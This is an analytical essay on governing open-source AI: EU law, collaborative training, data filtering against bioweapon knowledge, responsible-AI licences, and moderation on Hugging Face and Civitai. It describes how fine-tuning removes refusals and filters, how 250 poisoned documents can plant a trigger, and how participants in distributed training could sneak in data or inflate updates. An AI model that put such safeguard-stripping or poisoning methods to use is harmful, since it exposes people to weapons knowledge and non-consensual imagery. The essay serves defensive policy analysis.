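The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, has separate rules for open-source AI. It places most of its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. AI systems released under free and open-source licences fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or come under its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine.

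Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have their own duties. The provider of an open model is partly exempt if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if the provider publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training) and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or its provider charges for it.

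The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

| Provider's duty | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
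| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. An open-model provider can therefore be fined, but a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act cannot. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly delays to the rules for high-risk systems, but these did not change the exemptions for open models. Orrick reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

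Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so the Commission also had to decide when an altered model gets a new provider. Under its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations. A new provider of an ordinary model has duties only for the modification.

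Very few people who adapt open models come near that threshold. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power, even when it removes a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. The person who does it generally does not become a provider of the model, although other laws may apply to what they do with it. The threshold is based on computing power, which is easy to define but a poor guide to how much a change affects safety.

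The guidelines suggest that when a group of organisations develops an AI model together from the start, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, or sometimes the group itself. If the coordinator is the provider, it must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, even if other members collected the data. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the law gives one organisation the duty but no matching right to information from the others. The coordinator has to get that right by agreement, or refuse data from members who won't explain where it came from.

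## Who controls the parts of a collaboratively built AI model

A coordinator who has to describe a model's training data needs to know what the data contains. In a software project, whoever controls the repository can usually find out what went into the project, because almost everything passes through that repository. But a different organisation may hold each part of a language model.

### How a language model is made

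Developers build a language model in roughly these steps:

1. They collect the pre-training data, a huge body of text such as web pages, books and computer code, and clean it.
2. They write or choose the training code, the software that turns the text into a model.
3. They obtain computing power, for a large model usually thousands of specialised processors called GPUs.
4. They pre-train the model. The code takes the text in small pieces, called tokens, and keeps adjusting the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints.
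5. They post-train the model on a much smaller set of examples and human ratings, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.
6. They evaluate it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.
7. If the model is to be open, they publish the weights, and other people run, test and alter them.

Maintainers can read a software patch and revert it if it proves harmful, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights that way. The only sure way to remove a document's influence from a trained model is to retrain without that document. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers make critical safety decisions while they choose data and pre-train, so much of what affects a model's safety is already fixed when they release the weights. Few outsiders can take part in those early stages because training occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks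 or months, and even downloading and storing the data can be too much for a volunteer's computer. Tan, Vincent and colleagues add that volunteer communities cannot reliably provide the sustained work that safety testing needs.

### Fourteen open projects

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that publish their models' weights. They chose some projects from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and added community-led projects this method had missed. They sorted the collaboration the developers described into six domains.

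| Domain | What outsiders contribute | What keeps them out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Texts, translations, labels and quality ratings | Copyright, and owners' reluctance to share datasets that cost a lot to make |
| Software | Features, bug reports and versions for other systems | Specialist knowledge, and code tied to one organisation's systems |
| Computing power | Time on public supercomputers, credits from cloud companies | Cost |
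| Models | Advice and testing before release, altered versions afterwards | Secrecy and specialist knowledge before release |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and test results | Little |
| Non-technical work | Documentation, publicity and feedback | Little |

Data, computing power and the model itself determine most of what a model learns, and these are the areas outsiders find hardest to enter. This limits participation, but it also means few people are in a position to break a safety rule during training. A developer at SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, thought it would be "very unoptimized to have like 300 people involved" in training its models. At Ai2, an American research institute, outside partners have to agree on their role before the work begins, because joining late would change the experiments.

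AI Singapore, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, requires a contract for most outside contributions. The contract sets out what the partner will supply. A contract like this could also give the coordinator the right to learn where a partner's data came from, a right that EU law does not provide.

Stewards' control over a model drops sharply once its weights are public. A Meta employee told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama, the company's open-weight model, and its derivatives 650 million times and uploaded about 60,000 altered versions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a post-training dataset that outside developers used in more than 130 models within three months.

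The people who alter models also have little to lose by ignoring the original developers. Earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that users gather around a new model on Hugging Face and soon leave for a newer one. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, said many open AI projects disappear after a month or two. Linux maintainers can threaten to take away a role that a contributor spent years earning, but hardly anyone spends years on one version of a model.

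The 14 projects took five organisational forms:

| Form | Examples | Who decides before release |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's staff |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, within limits set by funders and partners |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, run by ten German organisations | The partners, under an agreement that gives each a task |
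| Community with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it |
| Community with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups of volunteers, with the last word at the company |

Volunteers do not have the final say over the model in any of the five. Each therefore has a steward, usually with more control over the training run than Torvalds has over the work that goes into Linux.

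Linåker and colleagues found it striking that safety was "largely absent" from their interviews, but this is weak evidence that the projects had no safety rules. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered collaboration, motives and governance, so a developer with a strict rule about dangerous data may not have mentioned it. The study also left out volunteers who only contribute, and they might have described the stewards' control differently.

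### BigScience, EleutherAI and Marin

BigScience was a workshop that built BLOOM, a multilingual model released under a licence that restricts some uses. More than 1,000 people from over 250 organisations joined. The organisers first invited 200 to 300 people, then opened the project to anyone interested. Volunteers divided into working groups on subjects such as data, model design and hardware.

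Hugging Face coordinated the project, and between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on it full-time. The French government supplied time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Only Hugging Face dealt with the computing centre's administrators, and the company's chief scientific officer had final authority over decisions.

Access to the supercomputer gave Hugging Face a power that stewards of ordinary open-source projects don't have. Volunteers who disagreed with a decision about BLOOM could have copied the code and much of the data, but not the supercomputer time. Forking a training run takes a computing centre or a great deal of money, in addition to the developers and users that a fork of Linux needs. Hugging Face in turn depended on the computing centre, which could presumably have withdrawn the machine.

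A developer from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience was "done by committee" and took a lot of work and time. The developer thought that a group trying to guide dozens of people ends up looking for compromise more than agreement.

EleutherAI tightly controls two widely used programs: GPT-NeoX, a library for training models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, which lets developers test different models on the same benchmarks in the same way. Dozens of organisations depend on GPT-NeoX in their working systems and thousands depend on the Harness, so the core team listens to suggestions but makes the decisions itself, to avoid breaking other people's work. Outsiders rarely contribute to GPT-NeoX anyway, because few have the expertise. EleutherAI controls research much less tightly. Members of its online community start projects and run them in their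 own chat channels, and when someone proposes a project that the staff like but have no time for, the staff may ask that person to lead it.

Control of the evaluation program could matter for safety. EleutherAI could add a test for dangerous knowledge, and thousands of developers could then use it. But EleutherAI could not make them run the test or stop them from releasing a model that did badly on it.

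Marin, a newer project that Linåker and colleagues mention but did not study, develops its models on GitHub from the start, with pull requests and public code review. Its organisers call this an "open lab". Most projects disclose how they trained a model only after its release, if at all. At Marin, people can object to a dataset before the training run begins, as kernel developers can object to a patch. But GitHub reviewers see the instructions for a run, not the run itself, so they have to trust that the people running it followed them.

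### Rules in deep-learning frameworks

Developers write training code with frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, so the frameworks' maintainers might seem well placed to set safety rules. Qiu and colleagues sorted the rules in the three projects' 109 documents into 17 themes. Most concern who holds which role, how people obtain it, how they choose and submit work, where they discuss it and how reviewers reach a decision. Three describe an acceptable contribution in terms of pull request size, documentation and code quality, which includes style, tests and backward compatibility.

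None of the 17 themes or the 33 practices that Qiu and colleagues recommend to maintainers concerns the safety of the models that people train with the frameworks. The closest guidance is in the projects' security files, which explain how to report a vulnerability in the framework itself. Of the 265 substantive changes that maintainers made to their rules, 120 refined the steps of an existing process. For example, PyTorch asked reviewers who had requested changes to look again within 24 hours of the author's response.

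The documents run only to the end of 2024. Qiu and colleagues also found that projects sometimes wrote a rule down long after people had begun to follow it, so the frameworks may have unrecorded safety practices. But the gap is understandable, because a framework's maintainers do not see what other people train with it, and its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. Maintainers could decline a feature whose main use was to strip safeguards from models, much as a kernel maintainer declines a patch, but someone else could still write the feature and publish it separately.

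### A rule that all training data must pass a filter

Suppose thirty groups build a model together. They collect the text, a company coordinates them, and a public computing centre supplies the GPUs. The project requires all pre-training data to pass a filter that removes text useful for making biological weapons.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter of this kind. A simple program approves any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which clears about 92% of documents. A small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then scores the rest, and the filter drops those that score too high. The whole job took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the second stage used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

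Because filtering takes so little compute, the coordinator can rerun the filter on everything the thirty groups send and does not have to trust them. Unlike a rule about AI-written code, this rule does not depend on the contributor's word, because the evidence is in the files. Enforcement gets harder at the later steps.

| Step | Who could break the rule | Who might notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
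| Writing the filter | The authors of the filter, by leaving out terms or setting the threshold too loosely | Reviewers of the filter, if they know enough biology | Whoever merges the filter's code |
| Collecting the text | A group that sends unfiltered text, by mistake or on purpose | The coordinator, by running the filter again | The coordinator, by refusing the text |
| Assembling the dataset | An engineer who adds another source after the filtering | Anyone able to compare the final files with the approved ones | Whoever controls the stored files |
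| Pre-training | People with accounts on the supercomputer, by pointing the code at other files | Colleagues who can read the run's logs | The coordinator or the computing centre |
| Post-training | Nobody, because the rule covers only pre-training data | Whoever tests the finished model for dangerous knowledge | The coordinator, by not releasing the weights |
| Use after release | Nobody, because the project's rule no longer applies | Possibly nobody | Nobody |

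The most likely breach is probably an honest mistake during assembly. Developers often finish pre-training with a shorter phase that has a higher share of instructive and specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues included such a phase and filtered its data too. A project that filtered its main dataset and later added scientific papers to improve its benchmark scores could fail to filter those papers, the part of its data richest in biology.

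The coordinator can guard against this by publishing fingerprints of the approved files and having the training code reject any others. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Chromium's servers enforce approvals in a similar way. But the people running the job can usually edit their own copy of the training code, so someone else needs access to the logs. The computing centre could halt the run within minutes, but it probably would not know what the files contained. At BigScience, only one organisation was in regular contact with the centre.

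The data filter is the hardest part to review. Few volunteers know which laboratory terms are dangerous, and it is hard to tell from the number alone that a threshold is too loose. Publishing the filter would let more people check it. But if the project also published the raw data, anyone could use the filter to find the dangerous documents.

Some harmful text will get through even if everybody follows the rule. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that leading developers' datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of having removed all of it. They also cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave when given a particular prompt. This danger is different from knowledge of weapons, and a filter for biology would miss it because the planted documents need not mention the subject. A group could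 therefore try to sabotage the model without breaking the rule.

It matters when a breach is found because the project cannot revert it. Linux maintainers who find a bad patch can remove it and keep the rest of the code. If someone finds in the final week that a third of the text skipped the filter, the coordinator can only release the model anyway, discard it, or repeat the training. A coordinator that had used up its supercomputer allowance would be under strong pressure to decide that the breach was minor.

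### How well filtering works

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the effect of a filter when people do apply it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of the data for the final phase. A third used the same filtered main dataset, but for the final phase the filter's second stage kept flagged documents that it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase's data to about 5%.

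O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Each question has four answers, and always picking the longest one gets 46% right, so they discarded the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

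On that version, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above one with "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The more important test for an open-weight model is whether its safeguard survives attempts to remove it. The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took about 10,000 steps and roughly 17 hours on two GPUs. Safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards. Their scores rose during the attack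 but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

Even fine-tuning with no harmful intent can remove a safeguard. When the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. This gives filtering an advantage for open models, because many people adapt them for harmless purposes and have no reason to check whether they have broken a safeguard.

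O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a high barrier, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run many more for little extra money. They think good data may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They also acknowledge that their models were small and less capable than other open models of the same size, and that factual questions do not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

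The filter failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, as the researchers intended, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

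In a 2025 footnote, O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness, arguing that someone who could find the dangerous text for the model could read it without the model's help. O'Brien (2026), the paper's first author, has since changed his mind. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, so a person who already has the right documents may gain a lot from a model that can work with them. He worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He wants open-weight developers to invest in models that can neither learn the dangerous knowledge nor reason about it when someone supplies it, and he thinks the science for this hardly exists yet.

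A reader of his earlier announcement of the paper raised a deeper objection, that a capable enough model might work out dangerous knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry, and that developers could prevent this only by removing the general knowledge or reasoning ability that makes the model useful. The experiments cannot test this, because their models have 6.9 billion weights, were not trained to compete with others, and are poor at such reasoning. The objection is stronger now than it was in 2025, because AI systems now prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics.

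Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered models. O'Brien's team suspects that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with bad requests can arise from almost any text. A steward could therefore reasonably require a filter for virology, but should not expect much from a filter for insults.

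Researchers have since tried to improve on filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping the whole document wastes good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in one part of the model during training so that developers can remove that part afterwards. The tests used small models, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology content as harmless stand-ins for the unwanted knowledge. The researchers expect the method to share filtering's weakness to attackers who supply the knowledge in the prompt.

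Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also suppressed the knowledge during training. They alternated ordinary training steps, which adjust the weights to predict text better, with "gradient ascent" steps, which adjust the weights to make the model worse on the subject they wanted to suppress. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Bringing a billion-weight model level with an unfiltered one took an attacker more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse on other text, though this trade-off became more favourable in larger models.

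If such methods work at scale, they will make a jointly built model safer but make the rule harder to check. A filter keeps dangerous text out of the training run, so the coordinator can inspect the files. Suppression needs examples of the unwanted text during training, so somebody has to store it and the training code has to treat it differently from everything else. A setting in the code would determine whether the same file teaches the model or makes it forget. The project would then have to control who can change that code and test the checkpoints during the run.

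Some developers already filter their data. A commenter replying to O'Brien's 2026 post cites a Reuters report that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, and calls the results on Moonshot's own benchmarks weak. Outsiders can test the model, but they cannot rerun a private filter on a private dataset. A community project that publishes its filter and data would at least let others check whether it followed its own rule.

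### Training on many owners' machines

In the example so far, one computing centre runs the training, but some projects spread it across internet-connected machines that belong to many owners. In 2024, Prime Intellect, an American company, pre-trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using computing power from 30 independent providers. Each machine receives a copy of the current weights, trains on its own share of the text for a while and sends back the change in its weights, called an update. The system averages the updates, distributes the new weights and repeats the cycle.

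When participants train the model on their own machines, the coordinator loses much of the power that Hugging Face had at BigScience. A participant can replace the filtered text with something else, and nobody can recognise a document in the update it sends, which is a list of numbers. Averaging the updates dilutes the effect. With a hundred equal participants, for example, each contributes a hundredth of the change. But a participant can make the same substitution in every round, or inflate its update to give it more weight.

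The coordinator can limit this in several ways, each with a gap:

- It can discard updates that differ greatly from the others. This catches crude sabotage, but a participant who changes only a little of the text will not stand out.
- It can test whether an update makes the model better at predicting ordinary text. An update from a participant who added forbidden virology papers would probably still pass.
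- It can assign each participant its text, repeat some of the work on a machine it trusts, and compare the results. This can reveal a swap, but it costs extra computing power, and different kinds of GPU give slightly different answers, so the comparison has to allow some room.

Suppose the coordinator repeats a random 5% of the work and always recognises a false result. A participant who cheats in one round has a 95% chance of going undetected, but one who cheats in 60 rounds has only about a 5% chance (0.95^60). Random checks therefore work well against someone who has to cheat often, for example to teach the model a whole field of science, but badly against someone who needs only a few hundred planted documents, if those documents still affect the model after the averaging.

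The work of outside machines is easier to check when they only produce text. In 2025 Prime Intellect post-trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, partly on machines whose owners it did not have to trust. These machines generated the model's practice answers, and a method called TOPLOC checked whether each answer came from the right model. This check can confirm that a participant did the assigned work but not that the assignment was safe, so the project still needs a trustworthy person to choose the tasks.

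Admission works much as it does for code. A project can admit only organisations it knows, which lets it rely on contracts and reputations but leaves it with fewer machines. It can also let anyone join and either rely on checks or require a deposit that participants lose if they submit a false result. With a deposit, even an anonymous participant who could return under a new name has something to lose.

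Whether anyone can halt a collaborative training run depends on its design. If one organisation averages the updates and hands out the weights, it can stop the run by switching off its servers. But the participants still have copies of the latest weights, and a group with enough machines could continue training without the filter. This is harder if each machine holds only a slice of the model, because the participants would have to pool their slices first. If the participants share the averaging, there may be no single server to switch off, and a person who discovered forbidden data halfway through the run would have to persuade most of them to stop.

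## Rules on how an open AI model may be used

Once a model's weights are public, any rule about its use has to govern strangers who run it on their own computers. Open-source developers had already faced this problem with smaller AI programs. The closest study of how they handled it is about a project for making deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's.

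### A deepfake project that opposed abuse

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people from the project, including developers, moderators and users, for *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. The project's leaders promoted its use for art, political commentary and learning about AI, and said publicly that they would not support non-consensual or otherwise unethical uses. Such uses were common, and a 2019 study had found that 96% of the deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

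The leaders had considered building limits into the program, such as a filter to block pornographic images, but decided against it because anyone with the source code could delete the filter. They also feared that it would drive users to a fork with no ethical guidelines or moderators. Other members thought that rival programs would spread the technology whatever the project did. One recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, copies of it multiplied.

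Members also blamed the project's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). It lets anyone run the program for any purpose and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. One leader said he could do nothing about this, although he had helped to choose the licence. Changing it later would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But the GPL only stopped the leaders from forbidding a use. They could still have put a filter in the official version, though others would have had the right to remove it.

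The leaders could, however, refuse to help. The software took some skill to set up, and users sought advice on the project's chat server and message board, where more than 500 were often online at once. The leaders banned people who asked for help with sexual deepfakes, and in their rules they threatened to immediately ban anyone who even discussed the subject. One leader thought refusing support was the best they could do, and he expected people who made such videos not to tell him.

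Companies the project depended on had more leverage over its leaders than the leaders had over users. After news reports linked the software to non-consensual pornography, Google dropped the project from its search results, GitHub put the repository behind a login page, and Discord, which hosted the chat server, banned some members. One leader said the project had written its public statements in response. He worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would remove the login page. The leaders thought this unfair because a rival project that linked to a pornographic website had apparently faced no such restrictions.

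The leaders did sometimes learn how people were using the software from its crash reports. One leader said some of these revealed pornographic uses. He conceded that he could be expected to ban the senders, but he tried not to read that part and used the reports to fix bugs. When Widder and colleagues asked a leader how he would feel about misuse, he said he would not feel particularly bad unless it went viral with the project's name attached.

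The study covers one project, which the researchers chose because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. All eleven interviewees were men who had answered an invitation the leaders helped write. People also may not behave as they say they do. Nobody counted the abusive videos made with the software or the users the bans turned away, so the interviews cannot show whether the leaders' beliefs about limits were right.

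### A filter in the program and a filter on the data

In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the program came with a filter that blocked sexual images, but anyone who downloaded it could switch the filter off. The company had trained the model on web pictures that included sexual ones, so the model could make such images once the filter was off. Within months, online communities were altering the model to make sexual images of real people. So far, this evidence supports the deepfake project's leaders.

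In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on pictures filtered to remove adult content, so this time users had no filter to switch off. Kamachee and colleagues compared the versions on Civitai, a popular site for sharing altered image models, by counting the sexual images and the models tagged as sexual.

| Version | Adult content in the training data | Search hits for sexual images | Models tagged as sexual | Such models for each other model |
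|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (2022) | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | Not reported | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Search hits fell more than a thousandfold between versions 1.x and 2.x, but this exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people made little of any kind with 2.x. Judging by the ratios, Civitai had about 75,700 non-sexual models based on 1.x and only about 930 based on 2.x. The share of all models tagged as sexual fell from about a third to about a sixth.

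Filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity. Users complained online that version 2.0 was bad at generating sexual content, but also at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the figures that Stability AI stopped filtering for its next major model, SDXL, after this backlash.

The deepfake project's leaders were therefore right to expect users to avoid a restricted version. These users did not need a fork, because they could keep using version 1.x. But the leaders' other argument, that anyone could easily remove a limit, does not hold for a limit on the training data. Users could still fine-tune version 2.x to make sexual images, but that takes more work than switching off a filter.

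### Responsible-AI licences

A steward can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. BigScience (2022) wrote a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, for its language model BLOOM. The licence lets anyone use, alter and share the model, but it forbids thirteen uses. These include using the model to break any applicable law, harm minors, harass or impersonate people, or spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others. The licence also forbids using it to give medical advice, predict whether someone will commit a crime, or publish text without saying that a machine wrote it.

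These restrictions are supposed to follow the model from user to user. Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM to answer customers' questions and sells the result to shops. The company can choose most of its own terms, but its contract with the shops must include the thirteen restrictions as an "enforceable provision". It must also give the shops a copy of BigScience's licence and require them to comply. A shop that passes the model on has the same duties towards the next user. The restrictions also cover a new model that someone trains on BLOOM's output to make it behave like BLOOM.

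When someone builds on a model and leaves out its use restrictions, people who download the later model may never learn that the restrictions exist. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this omission as one of the licence conflicts that arise when developers build on each other's models.

It is also unclear who could sue. BigScience's licence names the workshop's many participants as the licensor, and defines a licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023) examines a general version of the licence that other projects can adopt. Mitchell, a lawyer, imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He cannot tell from the text whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser,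 or whether the company would have to. The licence requires developers to make the restrictions enforceable, but it does not clearly require anyone to enforce them.

Mitchell compares this with a lawsuit over the GPL. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that had bought Vizio televisions but had not written their code, sued Vizio for the source code. If courts accept its argument, people whom a licence is meant to benefit might be able to enforce it. Mitchell would have preferred a licence that says so. It could give victims a right to sue, and require developers to act against their own users and report suspected violations to upstream developers. He thinks such terms would deter more people, at least among those whom a victim can identify and who have something to lose.

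The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide by two of the licence's promoters, leaves enforcement of the use restrictions to the discretion of whoever releases the model. It argues that the possibility of enforcement deters misuse even if nobody enforces the restrictions. It also concedes that the restrictions may not be enough once a model is openly available. Nobody appears to have sued over a breach of the restrictions.

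BigScience's licence gives the licensor one other power, the right to restrict a user's access remotely. That could work on a service the licensor runs, but BigScience has no connection to a copy on someone's laptop. Users need only make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version.

Kamachee and colleagues' study of ten popular open-weight video generators offers weak evidence about whether a licence ban affects how people use a model. Five of the ten have licences that forbid non-consensual sexual imagery. Of the four that people used disproportionately for sexual content, two had such a ban, as did three of the other six. With only ten models and no way to tell consensual from non-consensual content, this comparison could easily miss a small effect, though probably not a large one.

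BigScience intended the licence to work alongside other documents. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, some of whom worked on BigScience, describe three in *Stronger Together* (2023). An ethical charter records the values that participants agree on at the start, a model card describes what the model can and cannot do, and the licence turns some of this into legal terms. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly treats such licences as statements of commitments that other forms of oversight need to support.

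### The objection from software freedom

Free-software advocates reject these licences on principle because they limit "Freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The movement's founders oppose such limits even for good ends. A licence like BigScience's is not open source either, because the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour.

The licence's text supports part of the objection, because some of its restrictions also cover useful work. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, an online discussion that BigScience opened, a researcher objected to the rule that users must label machine-written text. The researcher studies how to get messages past censors by hiding them in ordinary-looking text, and a label would defeat the purpose. BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point. Similarly, the ban on breaking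 any applicable law would cover a dissident in a country that outlaws criticism of the government.

The RAIL Initiative responds that people with a harmless but forbidden use can ask the licensor for permission. This works only if the licensor answers, and a volunteer workshop may not have anyone to do so for long. The restrictions also burden legitimate users more than abusers. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model because its licence forbids medical advice, while someone who wants to harass a former partner is unlikely to read the licence.

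Supporters of restrictive licences, some of whom belong to the Ethical Source movement, put more weight on the developer's freedom than on the user's. They argue that people who give away their work should have a say in whether others use it to do harm. Evidence about enforcement won't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

Widder made a narrower argument on the Open Source Initiative's podcast. He said that projects can build restrictions into their software and remain open source. A programmer could remove such a restriction, which he called a "speed bump", but it would still hinder the many people who want to make abusive pornography and cannot program. This argument avoids most of the dispute over Freedom 0, because a filter in the official version, like a refusal to give advice, does not change anyone's legal rights.

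### Moderation by hosting platforms

People usually download open models from a few websites. The companies that run these sites can delete a model whatever its licence permits, because an open-source licence lets people copy a model but does not oblige anyone to host it. Hugging Face, one of these sites, had over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026), a non-profit that investigates online platforms. Hugging Face also had 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run an AI tool without installing anything.

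Hugging Face had no policy for harmful models when it faced its first well-known case, which Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe in *Moderating model marketplaces*. In 2022, the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and put it on Hugging Face. Other researchers objected, and users argued on the model's discussion pages. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the one-click tools for running it. The staff eventually blocked all access. One user protested that "a model is a tool". Members of the deepfake project had made a similar argument about their software.

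Hugging Face now prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent or involving minors. Outsiders have found many of the violations. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, by the news site 404 Media, attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and new laws. Users then organised to save the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some remained there for nearly five months despite several removal requests.

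*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a similar pattern on an online forum, where people shared more tools and links for making such images in July and August 2025. The rise was brief and came two months after Civitai's ban, so the ban may not have caused it.

Hugging Face has also enforced its rules unevenly. One of its founders removed a model that imitated the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, citing the site's ban on impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. When the news site Transformer followed up on users who had shared tools for making sexual deepfakes, Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content, but most still had their accounts and so could upload more. Transformer's report, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*,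 describes more such tools.

In July 2026, AI Forensics asked the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in a picture that was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone. Seven did so, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026). AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and found that 73% of the requests they received were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone, and nearly 7% involved a minor.

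The report brought political pressure. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what it checked before a Space went public. She added that in a review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked requests.

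Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some developers but said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the whole site. A week after its report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. This would take much less work than reading every request, because the site would only have to test each Space when its developer publishes or changes it. So Hugging Face may have had a workable way to find the worst tools, even if it was right about filtering.

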